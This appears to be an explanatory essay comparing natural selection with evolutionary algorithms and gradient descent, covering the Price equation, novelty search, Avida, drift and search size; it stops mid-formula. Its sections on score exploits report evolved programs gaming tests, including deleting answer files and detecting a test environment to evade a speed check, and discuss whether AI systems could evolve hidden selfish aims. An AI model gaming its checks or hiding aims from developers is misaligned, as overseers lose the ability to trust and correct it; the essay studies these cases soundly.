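# Biological evolution and evolutionary algorithms: how they differ, and whether human intelligence shows that general intelligence can arise by accident

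## Natural selection, evolutionary algorithms and the question they raise

Biological evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of populations over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described natural selection in 1858. It is the part of evolution that explains why living things fit their surroundings so well, and human intelligence is one of its products. Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs built on the same idea. Each keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, favours the better ones, varies them and repeats the process. Engineers have used these programs to design turbine blades, antennas and electrical circuits, but none has produced anything like a human mind.

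### Natural selection

The usual definition of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. His 1978 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, has three conditions: members of a species differ in body and behaviour (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, long-legged wolves catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and they leave more cubs, which also have long legs. After enough generations, long legs become common in the population without any individual wolf changing.

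The competition can be severe. The biologist T. Ryan Gregory notes in *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009) that an oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawning. Yet oyster numbers stay roughly level, so on average only two offspring per pair survive to breed.

In biology, the genotype is the set of inherited instructions carried in DNA, and the phenotype is the body and behaviour those instructions produce. Fitness is a genotype's expected reproductive success in a given environment. Strength and health matter to fitness only if they affect reproduction, so a trait that lengthens life without adding offspring does not increase fitness.

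Lewontin's conditions are a good working definition, but they don't fit every case. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith imagined two variants that leave equal numbers of offspring, one of them in half the time. The faster one spreads, even though the conditions require a difference in number of offspring. Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, pointed out that the parents with the most offspring might be those whose offspring don't resemble them, in which case the population need not change. He proposed a single requirement instead, a positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent has and the average character of those offspring.

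Gregory writes that natural selection "cannot have plans, goals, or intentions", and it cannot make a trait more common because the trait will be useful later. Darwin conceded in 1868 that the name was bad in some respects, since it suggests conscious choice. Even so, adaptations do not come about by chance. Mutations, the copying errors that supply new variants, are random with respect to their effects on the organism, but the sorting that follows is not random. So calling human intelligence an "accident" can mean that nobody planned it, which is true of everything natural selection has produced, or that it was a fluke, which is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

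### How an evolutionary algorithm works

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and trying a different one if it learned badly. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

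In the programs that people went on to write, a fitness function does most of the judging. This is a rule, written by a person, that gives each candidate its score. The loop around it is much the same everywhere, and Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Create a population of candidates at random.
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function.
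3. Pick parents, usually with better odds for higher scores.
4. Make offspring by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by mutation, which makes small random changes to one candidate.
5. Score the offspring and put them in place of some or all of the old population.
6. Go back to step 3, until a candidate is good enough or the time is up.

Evolutionary algorithms have counterparts to genotype and phenotype. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes a robot that has to find its way through a room in at most 100 moves. Two bits can encode a move forward, backward, left or right, so a 200-bit string encodes a whole route. The string is the genotype and the route is the phenotype. The fitness function runs the route and measures how far from the exit the robot ends up.

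Carr (2014), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to find the whole number x from 0 to 31 that maximizes 3x − x²/10. School algebra gives the answer, x = 15, with a value of 22.5, but the program uses only the scores of the numbers it tries. Each candidate is a five-bit binary number, so 01110 stands for 14. The first ten candidates come from coin tosses.

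| String | x | Score | Chance at each draw | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 11 | 20.9 | 14.2% | 0 |
| 11010 | 26 | 10.4 | 7.0% | 2 |
| 00010 | 2 | 5.6 | 3.8% | 0 |
| 01110 | 14 | 22.4 | 15.2% | 2 |
| 01100 | 12 | 21.6 | 14.6% | 1 |
| 11110 | 30 | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10110 | 22 | 17.6 | 11.9% | 1 |
| 01001 | 9 | 18.9 | 12.8% | 2 |
| 00011 | 3 | 8.1 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 10001 | 17 | 22.1 | 15.0% | 1 |

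The scores add up to 147.6, an average of 14.76. A string's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by that total, and the same string can be chosen more than once. By chance, the low-scoring string 11010 is chosen twice and the high-scoring string 01011 is not chosen at all.

The program then pairs the ten parents. For crossover, it cuts both strings in each pair at the same random point and swaps their tails.

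| Parents | Cut after | Offspring | x | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01100, 11010 | bit 2 | 01010, 11100 | 10, 28 | 20.0, 5.6 |
| 01110, 01001 | bit 4 | 01111, 01000 | 15, 8 | 22.5, 17.6 |
| 00011, 11010 | bit 4 | 01010 (after mutation), 11011 | 10, 27 | 20.0, 8.1 |
| 10110, 01110 | no cut | 10110, 01110 | 22, 14 | 17.6, 22.4 |
| 10001, 01001 | bit 3 | 10001, 01001 | 17, 9 | 22.1, 18.9 |

In the third pair, crossover gives 00010 (2), and a mutation then flips the second bit to make 01010 (10). In the last pair, the swap has no effect because both strings end in 01.

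The new average is 17.48. Most of the gain came from selection, since the ten parents already average 17.28. Crossover then lowered the average to 16.04, because the new combinations were on balance worse than the strings they came from, although one of them was 01111, the best possible string. The single mutation brought the average back up. Carr added that mutation by hand as an illustration; at the stated rate of one flip per thousand bits, a population this size would have one about every twenty generations. In biology too, selection changes the proportions of what already exists, while mutation and recombination produce the novelties, most of which are useless or harmful.

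According to Mitchell, a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, and two runs of the same program usually go differently. In another of Carr's examples, a population of 100 strings, each 20 bits long, evolves towards a string of all ones. After 200 generations, two of the three runs had reached that string, and the third was two bits short.

### The main families

Several groups developed evolutionary algorithms independently in the 1960s. At the University of Michigan, John Holland developed genetic algorithms, the bit-string kind just described, both to understand adaptation in nature and to put it to use, and he published a book on them in 1975. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel devised evolution strategies for engineering problems in which a candidate is a list of real numbers. Mutation adds a little random noise to each number, and in the classic versions the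 amount of noise also evolves. Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming, which he used to evolve simple abstract machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence.

Genetic programming came later, taking shape in the early 1990s largely through the work of John Koza. Its candidates are computer programs represented as branching trees, and crossover swaps branches between them. In *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, Clegg (2008) counts analogue circuit designs, some of them patented, among the method's best results. Clegg also notes a persistent problem called bloat, in which the programs fill up with code that does nothing.

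Neuroevolution applies evolutionary algorithms to neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In 1995, Mitchell already listed network weights among the things people evolved. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a well-known later method, in 2002. It evolves the weights and the wiring together. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), it also sorts networks into species to give new structures some protection while they are still unproven. The borders between all these families have since blurred, and Eiben and Schoenauer treat the older ones as "dialects" of one technique.

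### How gradient descent differs

Today's large AI models are neural networks too, but developers usually train them by gradient descent, which adjusts a single network rather than a population. Developers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. The program then computes the slope of the error for every weight, meaning how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In symbols, the update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for its slopes and η for the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network.

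If a model has a single weight w, currently 3, and its error is (w − 5)², the slope of the error is −4, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 3.4. An evolution strategy does not use the slope. It might test weights of 2.9 and 3.1, get errors of 4.41 and 3.61, and move towards 3.1. With one weight, the two methods work about equally well. With a billion weights, one pass of backpropagation gives the slope for every weight, while an evolution strategy gets only one number from each copy of the network it tests.

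That arithmetic long persuaded researchers that evolution could not handle very large networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found otherwise, at least for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model that has already learned from a great deal of text. Their program makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εₙ to the weights of each, scores the copies on a task and rescales the scores to give Rₙ. It then moves the original weights θ by the average of the noise, weighted by score:

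θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

where α again sets the size of the step. Only 30 copies were needed for models with billions of weights. On a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given numbers and basic arithmetic, one model with 3 billion weights went from 10 per cent correct to 60.5 per cent. The best of the gradient-based reinforcement learning methods that Qiu and colleagues tried got it to 32.5. There may be a price. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* did not look closely at what the models lost during continued training, an omission that *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) set out to repair, and the title gives the outcome.

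All these models had also learned nearly everything they knew by gradient descent before the evolution strategy was applied. Training from scratch is harder, but in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to do it for a small language model, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text slightly better than a network of a different design that they had trained by gradient descent. They also showed mathematically that, for very large networks and small enough noise, the evolution strategy's step converges on the gradient descent step.

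Gradient descent has less in common with natural selection than evolutionary algorithms do, because it involves no rivals, parents or offspring. But in both gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms, unlike in natural selection, a person decides beforehand what counts as better.

### General intelligence and the human case

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. The string 01111 is an excellent answer to only one question, whereas people learn algebra, chess and surgery, none of which existed when human brains reached their present size. Turing had something like this breadth in mind when he hoped that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

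Life began about 4 billion years ago, and nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago. Over the last 4 million years, about a thousandth of life's history, brain size in the human line roughly tripled.

Eiben and Schoenauer call natural evolution "a powerful problem solver" that got from chaos to *Homo sapiens* in a couple of billion years, but nobody set it a problem. Evolutionary algorithms work on problems that people set, and their results have been useful but much narrower. In 2008 Clegg observed that no one had yet evolved the design of a car or a house, because the search becomes unmanageable as the number of parts increases. The computer scientists Miikkulainen and Forrest, in *A Biological Perspective on Evolutionary Computation* (2021), reported more impressive achievements but still found that they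 "pale in comparison" with those of biology, and supported this judgment by comparing the two on six points.

Natural selection has no goal, yet it produced general intelligence, while evolutionary algorithms, which do have goals, have not. Possible explanations include differences in what is selected, the amount of search, how variation arises, the source of new problems, and what individuals learn within a lifetime. A further question is how much can be inferred from this single success about whether general intelligence tends to appear when nobody is aiming at it. Some writers infer from it that machine intelligence must be feasible, which is known as the evolutionary argument. But something feasible can still be very unlikely to happen unplanned, and the only history available for judging the odds is one in which general intelligence did appear.

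## What nature selects and what an algorithm scores

In Carr's worked example, the string 01110 scores 22.4 in any population and in every generation, because the score comes from a formula that somebody wrote beforehand. A wolf has no such preset score, so to find out how fit it is, a biologist has to count its cubs or estimate the count from similar wolves, and the answer depends on the winter, the prey and the other wolves. The 2020 review *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* notes that nothing physical in nature corresponds to an objective fitness function.

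An evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate a score and makes the candidate's number of offspring depend on that score, whereas an organism has a number of offspring but no separate score.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist working in London, published an equation that applies to both processes. It gives the change in the average of any measurable character from one generation to the next. In slightly simpler notation than that of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

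Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the character, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive if parents with more of the character leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. The transmission term, E(w Δz), averages that difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring.

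Suppose four plants each reproduce without a partner, and poor soil leaves every offspring 2 cm shorter than its parent.

| Plant | Height (z) | Offspring | Relative fitness (w) | Height of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | 20 cm | 2 | 1 | 18 cm |
| C | 30 cm | 2 | 1 | 28 cm |
| D | 40 cm | 4 | 2 | 38 cm |

The parents average 25 cm. The covariance, which measures the effect of selection, is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z: (0 + 20 + 30 + 80)/4 − 1 × 25 = 7.5. The transmission term, which here measures the effect of the soil, is (0 − 2 − 2 − 4)/4 = −2. Together they give a rise of 5.5 cm, which matches the eight offspring's average of 30.5 cm.

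The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict how any real population will change. Critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told this, and he values the equation as a general definition of selection.

It also holds for Carr's genetic algorithm. When the character is the score, selection accounts for 2.52 of the 2.72 points gained in one generation, and transmission (crossover and mutation) accounts for the other 0.20. The arithmetic is the same as for the plants, but the covariance has a different source. In the program, it comes from Carr's rule for drawing parents, which gives higher scorers more offspring on average. Nobody chose height as a criterion for the plants. Tall plants may catch more light in this field, and in a windier one the covariance could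 be negative.

The number of offspring a parent leaves depends partly on luck. If a landslide had buried plant A, the equation would still show selection for height. Gardner proposes replacing each parent's actual count with its expected count, the average over everything that might have happened.

That expectation can change even when the organism doesn't. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives an example in which animals do better by behaving selfishly but suffer from the selfishness of others. With invented numbers, each animal might leave 10 offspring if none is selfish, while a lone selfish animal would leave 12. If all are selfish, each leaves 7, and a lone unselfish animal leaves 5. Selfish animals always leave more offspring than their unselfish neighbours, so selfishness spreads, and the average falls from 10 to 7. Under a fixed fitness function, the spread of a higher-scoring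 variant cannot lower everyone's score. However, some programs score candidates against one another, which is a form of coevolution.

### Six points of comparison

Whether there is a score is relevant to several of the six points in Miikkulainen and Forrest's comparison, though they don't list it as a separate point.

| Point of comparison | In biology | In evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
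| Open-endedness: new and more complex forms keep appearing | Apparent | Only beginnings |
| Major transitions: independent units become parts of a new kind of individual | Transformed life several times | Minor, or engineered by people |
| Neutrality and drift: changes that don't affect fitness, and changes due to chance | Essential | Minimal |
| Multi-objectivity: success depends on several things at once | Implicit | Explicit |
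| Mapping from genotype to phenotype | Complex and indirect | Mostly direct |
| Coevolution: populations are part of each other's environment | Everywhere | Constrained and scripted |

Miikkulainen and Forrest expected that more computing power and richer simulated environments would bring algorithms closer to biology on open-endedness, multi-objectivity and coevolution. They were less confident about the other differences. Algorithms typically use small populations and strong selection, which quickly remove the neutral and slightly harmful variants that later improvements can build on. Direct encodings do not scale to biological complexity. Biologists can describe major transitions but cannot yet explain how they happened, so programmers have no known mechanism to copy.

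### Many goals at once

A bird that spends the day looking for food can't spend it courting or guarding chicks. All three affect how many offspring it leaves, and nobody sets how much each one counts. If an extra day of guarding saves more chicks than an extra day of foraging feeds, guarding spreads, though the balance may be different on the next island. Miikkulainen and Forrest call biology's many objectives implicit because the trade-offs between them follow from selection on reproduction.

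Some algorithms work this way, with a single high-level score such as games won or money earned in a market. That score is often too weak a signal. If every early candidate loses every game, they all score the same and the program can't select the promising ones. Designers then measure the factors that contribute to success separately.

Suppose bridge A costs 10 million and carries 50 tonnes, bridge B costs 20 million and carries 80, and bridge C costs 25 million and carries 70. B is both cheaper and stronger than C, so C drops out. A is cheaper but B is stronger, so both stay. Such unbeaten designs form the Pareto front. A program like NSGA-II searches for the whole front, and a person then picks a design from it. Lexicase selection instead chooses each parent by shuffling the tests, keeping the candidates that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one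 is left or the tests run out. A candidate that is poor on average but excellent on a few tests can therefore still have offspring.

Both techniques can handle many objectives, but a person has to list them. Miikkulainen and Forrest describe this as "a tool for expressing principles of human design", and so a departure from biology. In nature, populations that make different trade-offs can also become separate species, each with its own niche. Species do not form in evolutionary algorithms unless the programmer adds a mechanism for it, as in NEAT.

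### When a score points the wrong way

A score can lead a search away from the goal it was meant to reward, a problem researchers call deception. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out, so a score based on how close they are to getting out would penalize that necessary first step.

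They tested the problem on simulated robots in a maze. A neural network steers each robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. In the ordinary version, a robot's fitness is a constant minus its distance from the goal when time runs out. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. A robot stuck in one scores well, while a robot that takes the right route scores badly until it has gone most of the way.

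The alternative was novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. The novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the k robots that finished nearest to it, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier novel ones. In words, it is the average distance to the nearest neighbours. Both versions used NEAT with identical settings. A third version chose parents at random.

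| Reward | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as selecting parents by their closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, selecting by closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

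The last column shows the limits of the method. Once robots could leave the maze, they could stay novel indefinitely by wandering to different parts of the empty space outside. Novelty search also still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions. When they compared them only by distance from the goal, so that robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. A later family of methods, called quality diversity, rewards both novelty and performance.

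Natural selection also differs from novelty search. Being different does not generally bring more offspring, although some traits help only while they are rare. The maze results show that a search with a goal can do worse than one without when the route to the goal passes through positions that score poorly.

### Steps that pay for themselves

A search can also fail because its goal is too far away to guide it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied this in Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. Programs needed energy to run, and a program that evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions received energy faster and so copied itself faster.

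The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Rewards rose with difficulty, from multiplying the energy supply by 2 for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded. It evolved in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though those populations tried more genotypes on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million. No particular simpler function was necessary. Lenski and colleagues also withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions in 360 other populations, and EQU evolved in 124 of them.

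The researchers traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. The program needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The previous mutation had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

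Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function, EQU, that builds on simpler functions that were also useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such a situation, and that EQU never evolved without it. This is a good answer about how complex traits can evolve, but it leaves open how often such steps exist in nature. In Avida, a person chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones. If human intelligence also needed a series of intermediate abilities, each had to be useful when it arose, or at least not too harmful, without anyone arranging for that.

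### Getting what the score asks for

Even a score that gives plenty of guidance may reward something its author didn't intend. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, scoring them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the clock started.

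Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He then scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The new winners were long poles with heavy tops, which toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. When given a buggy sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely the output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

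Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria randomized the inputs, but this only partly worked, because organisms then evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, and some of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

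Miikkulainen and Forrest remark that nature has no distinction between a clever exploit and a real solution. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest has not broken any rules, because nobody specified how birds should raise their young. The distinction exists only when someone intended a particular result. Anyone who wanted to evolve general intelligence by scoring it would therefore need a measure that nothing simpler than general intelligence could satisfy.

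### Breeders, enzymes and AI developers

Dog breeding combines features of both processes. Dogs mutate, inherit and reproduce as wolves do, but a breeder decides which of them mate. Lewontin's conditions hold for both, since they apply regardless of who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, recall that Darwin used breeding to lead readers gradually to natural selection. He began with "methodical" selection, in which breeders have an aim, went on to "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to, and ended with selection by nature alone. No sharp line separates these stages. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test house cats barely qualify, because most choose their own mates.

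A breeder also differs somewhat from a fitness function. Breeders can change which traits they want after seeing a litter, and a dog that dies before it can breed leaves no offspring, even if the breeder would have chosen it.

Directed evolution of enzymes uses real biological molecules, but it is closer to an evolutionary algorithm than to natural selection. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Chemists create random variants of an enzyme, test how well each does a chosen job, such as speeding up a useful reaction, and multiply the best. They set the goal in advance, as in Carr's program. Avida is pure software, but in one respect it is closer to nature, because its organisms copy themselves and no step in the program ranks them and picks the parents. Whether a process runs on DNA or on a computer is therefore a poor guide to whether it selects as nature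 does.

People disagree about how closely AI development resembles natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and they place AI development far from the standard case. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas freely between lineages, and decide which systems to build, release or withdraw. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, since people also breed dogs to fight. They also agree that Hendrycks's worry would apply to AI systems that had "gone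 feral" by starting to copy themselves without supervision.

Domestication seems the better description as long as people control which systems get copied. But unconscious selection and Krcah's toppling poles both show that people can control reproduction without controlling every trait. Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system might hide selfish aims from its developers. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect hidden selfishness to build up over generations without developers acting against it. Ofria's organisms weaken that reply, because selection alone produced behaviour that got them past the test even though they had no aims to hide. However, Ofria noticed the behaviour and eventually found a remedy.

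### Whether natural selection has an objective

Biologists often describe organisms as maximizing their fitness, which makes natural selection sound like an algorithm with a score. The best case for taking this literally comes from the Price equation. If the character is the inherited part of fitness, its covariance with fitness equals its own variance, which is never negative. Ronald Fisher reached this result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Gardner argues that this gives selection a direction and explains why organisms look designed to maximize their fitness. The idea is also useful in research. Biologists work out what an optimal animal would do and compare it with real ones, and a large mismatch usually means that they have misunderstood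 something about the animal.

The case against starts from the words "due to natural selection". In the example of the selfish animals, selection directly raises average fitness, but the worsening social environment lowers it by more. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* reports population geneticists' finding that average fitness can also fall when recombination breaks up combinations of genes. *The inclusive fitness controversy* distinguishes between assuming that organisms are optimal as a research method and claiming that nature tends to produce optimal organisms. The paper casts doubt on the stronger claim, because steady improvement depends on a stable environment, on how much chance interferes and on the genetics of the trait.

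Those who accept maximization still disagree about what organisms maximize. The usual candidate is inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on relatives as well as on its own offspring, weighted by relatedness. It implies Hamilton's rule, that selection favours helping when c < rb, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the relative and r their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Other biologists have recently proposed an alternative, "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reject it and defend the original, but even they describe maximization as a useful approximation, in which organisms appear "as if" designed to maximize their fitness.

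Selection has a direction at any given moment, but saying that the resulting organisms have an "objective" is only a way of speaking, though a useful one. A fitness function exists before the program runs, and the program cannot choose parents without it. Nature has no such separate component. The objective Gardner has in mind is leaving descendants, and intelligence serves it only where more intelligent animals leave more descendants, even after accounting for the resources needed to grow and feed a larger brain.

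## Populations, time and computation

The largest of Carr's examples evolved 100 strings for 200 generations and scored about 20,000 candidates. In 2004 the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated, very roughly, that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth (10³⁰ is a 1 followed by 30 zeros). Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) cites his estimate alongside counts of organisms alive now. Bacteria and similar cells alone number 4 to 6 × 10³⁰, so Baum's low figure is too low if microbes count. His high figure is more plausible. If the number of cells had stayed the same for 3.5 billion years and each cell had lived for a year, the total would be about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

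Baum wanted to show that even this many creatures could not have tried every possible genome. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of only 67 letters has more than 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters. Evolution must therefore have built on partial successes.

Populations in the human line were much smaller. Before farming, fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations have passed in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees.

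| Search | Alive at once | Generations | Candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life on Earth | about 5 × 10³⁰ today | – | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | under 10⁷ | about 240,000 | under 2.4 × 10¹² |
| Avida, all nine functions rewarded | about 3,600 | – | about 12 million genotypes |
| Carr's string of ones | 100 | 200 | about 20,000 |

The size of a search is a poor guide to its efficiency. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU tried nearly twice as many genotypes as the others but never evolved EQU. Brain size in the human line tripled over at most a few trillion individuals, a tiny share of all the creatures that have lived, but the line started with an ape's brain, which had taken all of earlier evolution to produce.

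### When chance overwhelms selection

Population size also determines how small an improvement selection can pick out. In any finite population, variants become more or less common by chance, a process called genetic drift. Let s be a variant's advantage, so that s = 0.01 means 1 per cent more offspring on average, and let N be the number of individuals. Drift overwhelms selection when s is much smaller than 1/N. In the models in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), selection's influence on a single gene rises most steeply around s = 1/N.

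For humans they use an effective population size of about 10,000, meaning the size of an idealized population that would undergo as much genetic drift as the real one. It is usually well below the actual number of people, because populations grow and shrink and some people leave far more descendants than others. With N = 10,000, the boundary lies at s = 0.0001, or one extra offspring in 10,000.

A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a single new copy of a variant eventually takes over the whole population:

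P = (1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

This version is for organisms with one copy of each gene. People have two, which changes the details but not the pattern.

| Effect on number of offspring | Ns | Chance of taking over, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% fewer | −1 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| None | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001% more | 0.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% more | 1 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% more | 10 | 20 in 10,000 |
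| 1% more | 100 | 198 in 10,000 |

A mutation that increases the number of offspring by 1 per cent disappears 98 times out of 100, usually while it has only a few carriers. On average it has to arise about 50 times before one copy spreads. In a small population, a mutation that increases the number of offspring by only 0.001 per cent is hardly more likely to take over than one that has no effect. In a population of 10 million, it would be 200 times as likely to take over as one that has no effect.

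Selection can still work on many weak variants at once, controlling their total even when it doesn't firmly control any single gene. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had a good and a bad version, and Ns was only 0.4. Chance alone would leave about 500 good versions per individual. Judging from the strength of the effect they report, selection kept the number at roughly 670, which chance would practically never produce.

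Evolutionary algorithms have small populations, so under selection as weak as nature's they would mostly drift. With 100 candidates, a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring has a 2.3 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral one. Programmers therefore make selection strong. Carr's rule gave the string 01110 an expected 52 per cent more offspring than the average string. Selection is stronger still in a program that always breeds from the better half of its population, because even a tiny difference in score can decide whether a candidate has any offspring.

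Miikkulainen and Forrest describe this as a choice made for efficiency. It is sensible for a run of a few hundred generations, even though the population soon becomes uniform and settles on a nearby good solution. Hledík and colleagues note that breeders face the same trade-off. Beyond some optimum, stronger selection brings faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run.

### Information gained per generation

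In *Why have sex?*, MacKay (2002) measured the speed of evolution in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good (1) or bad (0), and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives.

If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation after a short initial spurt, however long the genome is. Gains are slow because most mutations do harm once a genome is better than random. In a genome with 900 good bits out of 1,000, a random flip lowers fitness nine times out of ten. More mutation gives selection more differences to work on, but it also lowers the population's average fitness.

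Sex avoids this. Each child in the model takes each bit from one parent or the other at random, so children are on average as good as their parents. They still differ from one another by an amount that grows with the square root of the genome size, G, and keeping the better half raises the average by an amount proportional to that variation. MacKay simulated 1,000 individuals with 1,000 bits each, with half the bits good at the start. His theory, which the simulation matched closely, predicts that the sexual population reaches a perfect score after about 80 generations. With mutation alone, the theory predicts between 1,000 and 2,000 generations. For a genome with 100 million letters that matter, √G is 10,000, so the advantage would be much larger.

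MacKay acknowledges that the model is crude. It assumes that each gene adds its own small amount to fitness. Where genes depend on one another, recombination can do harm, as crossover did in Carr's example. The population must also be large enough, because if N is much below √G, some bad bits spread to the whole population by chance and stay there. MacKay cites a stricter requirement from Baum and colleagues, √G(log G)², which for 100 million letters is more than 3 million individuals (using natural logarithms). With an effective size of 10,000, the human line probably got much less than the full benefit.

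Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They define information as the difference selection makes to the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes, compared with mutation and drift alone. If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, that counts as 2n bits. The gain per generation cannot exceed

k · N · C

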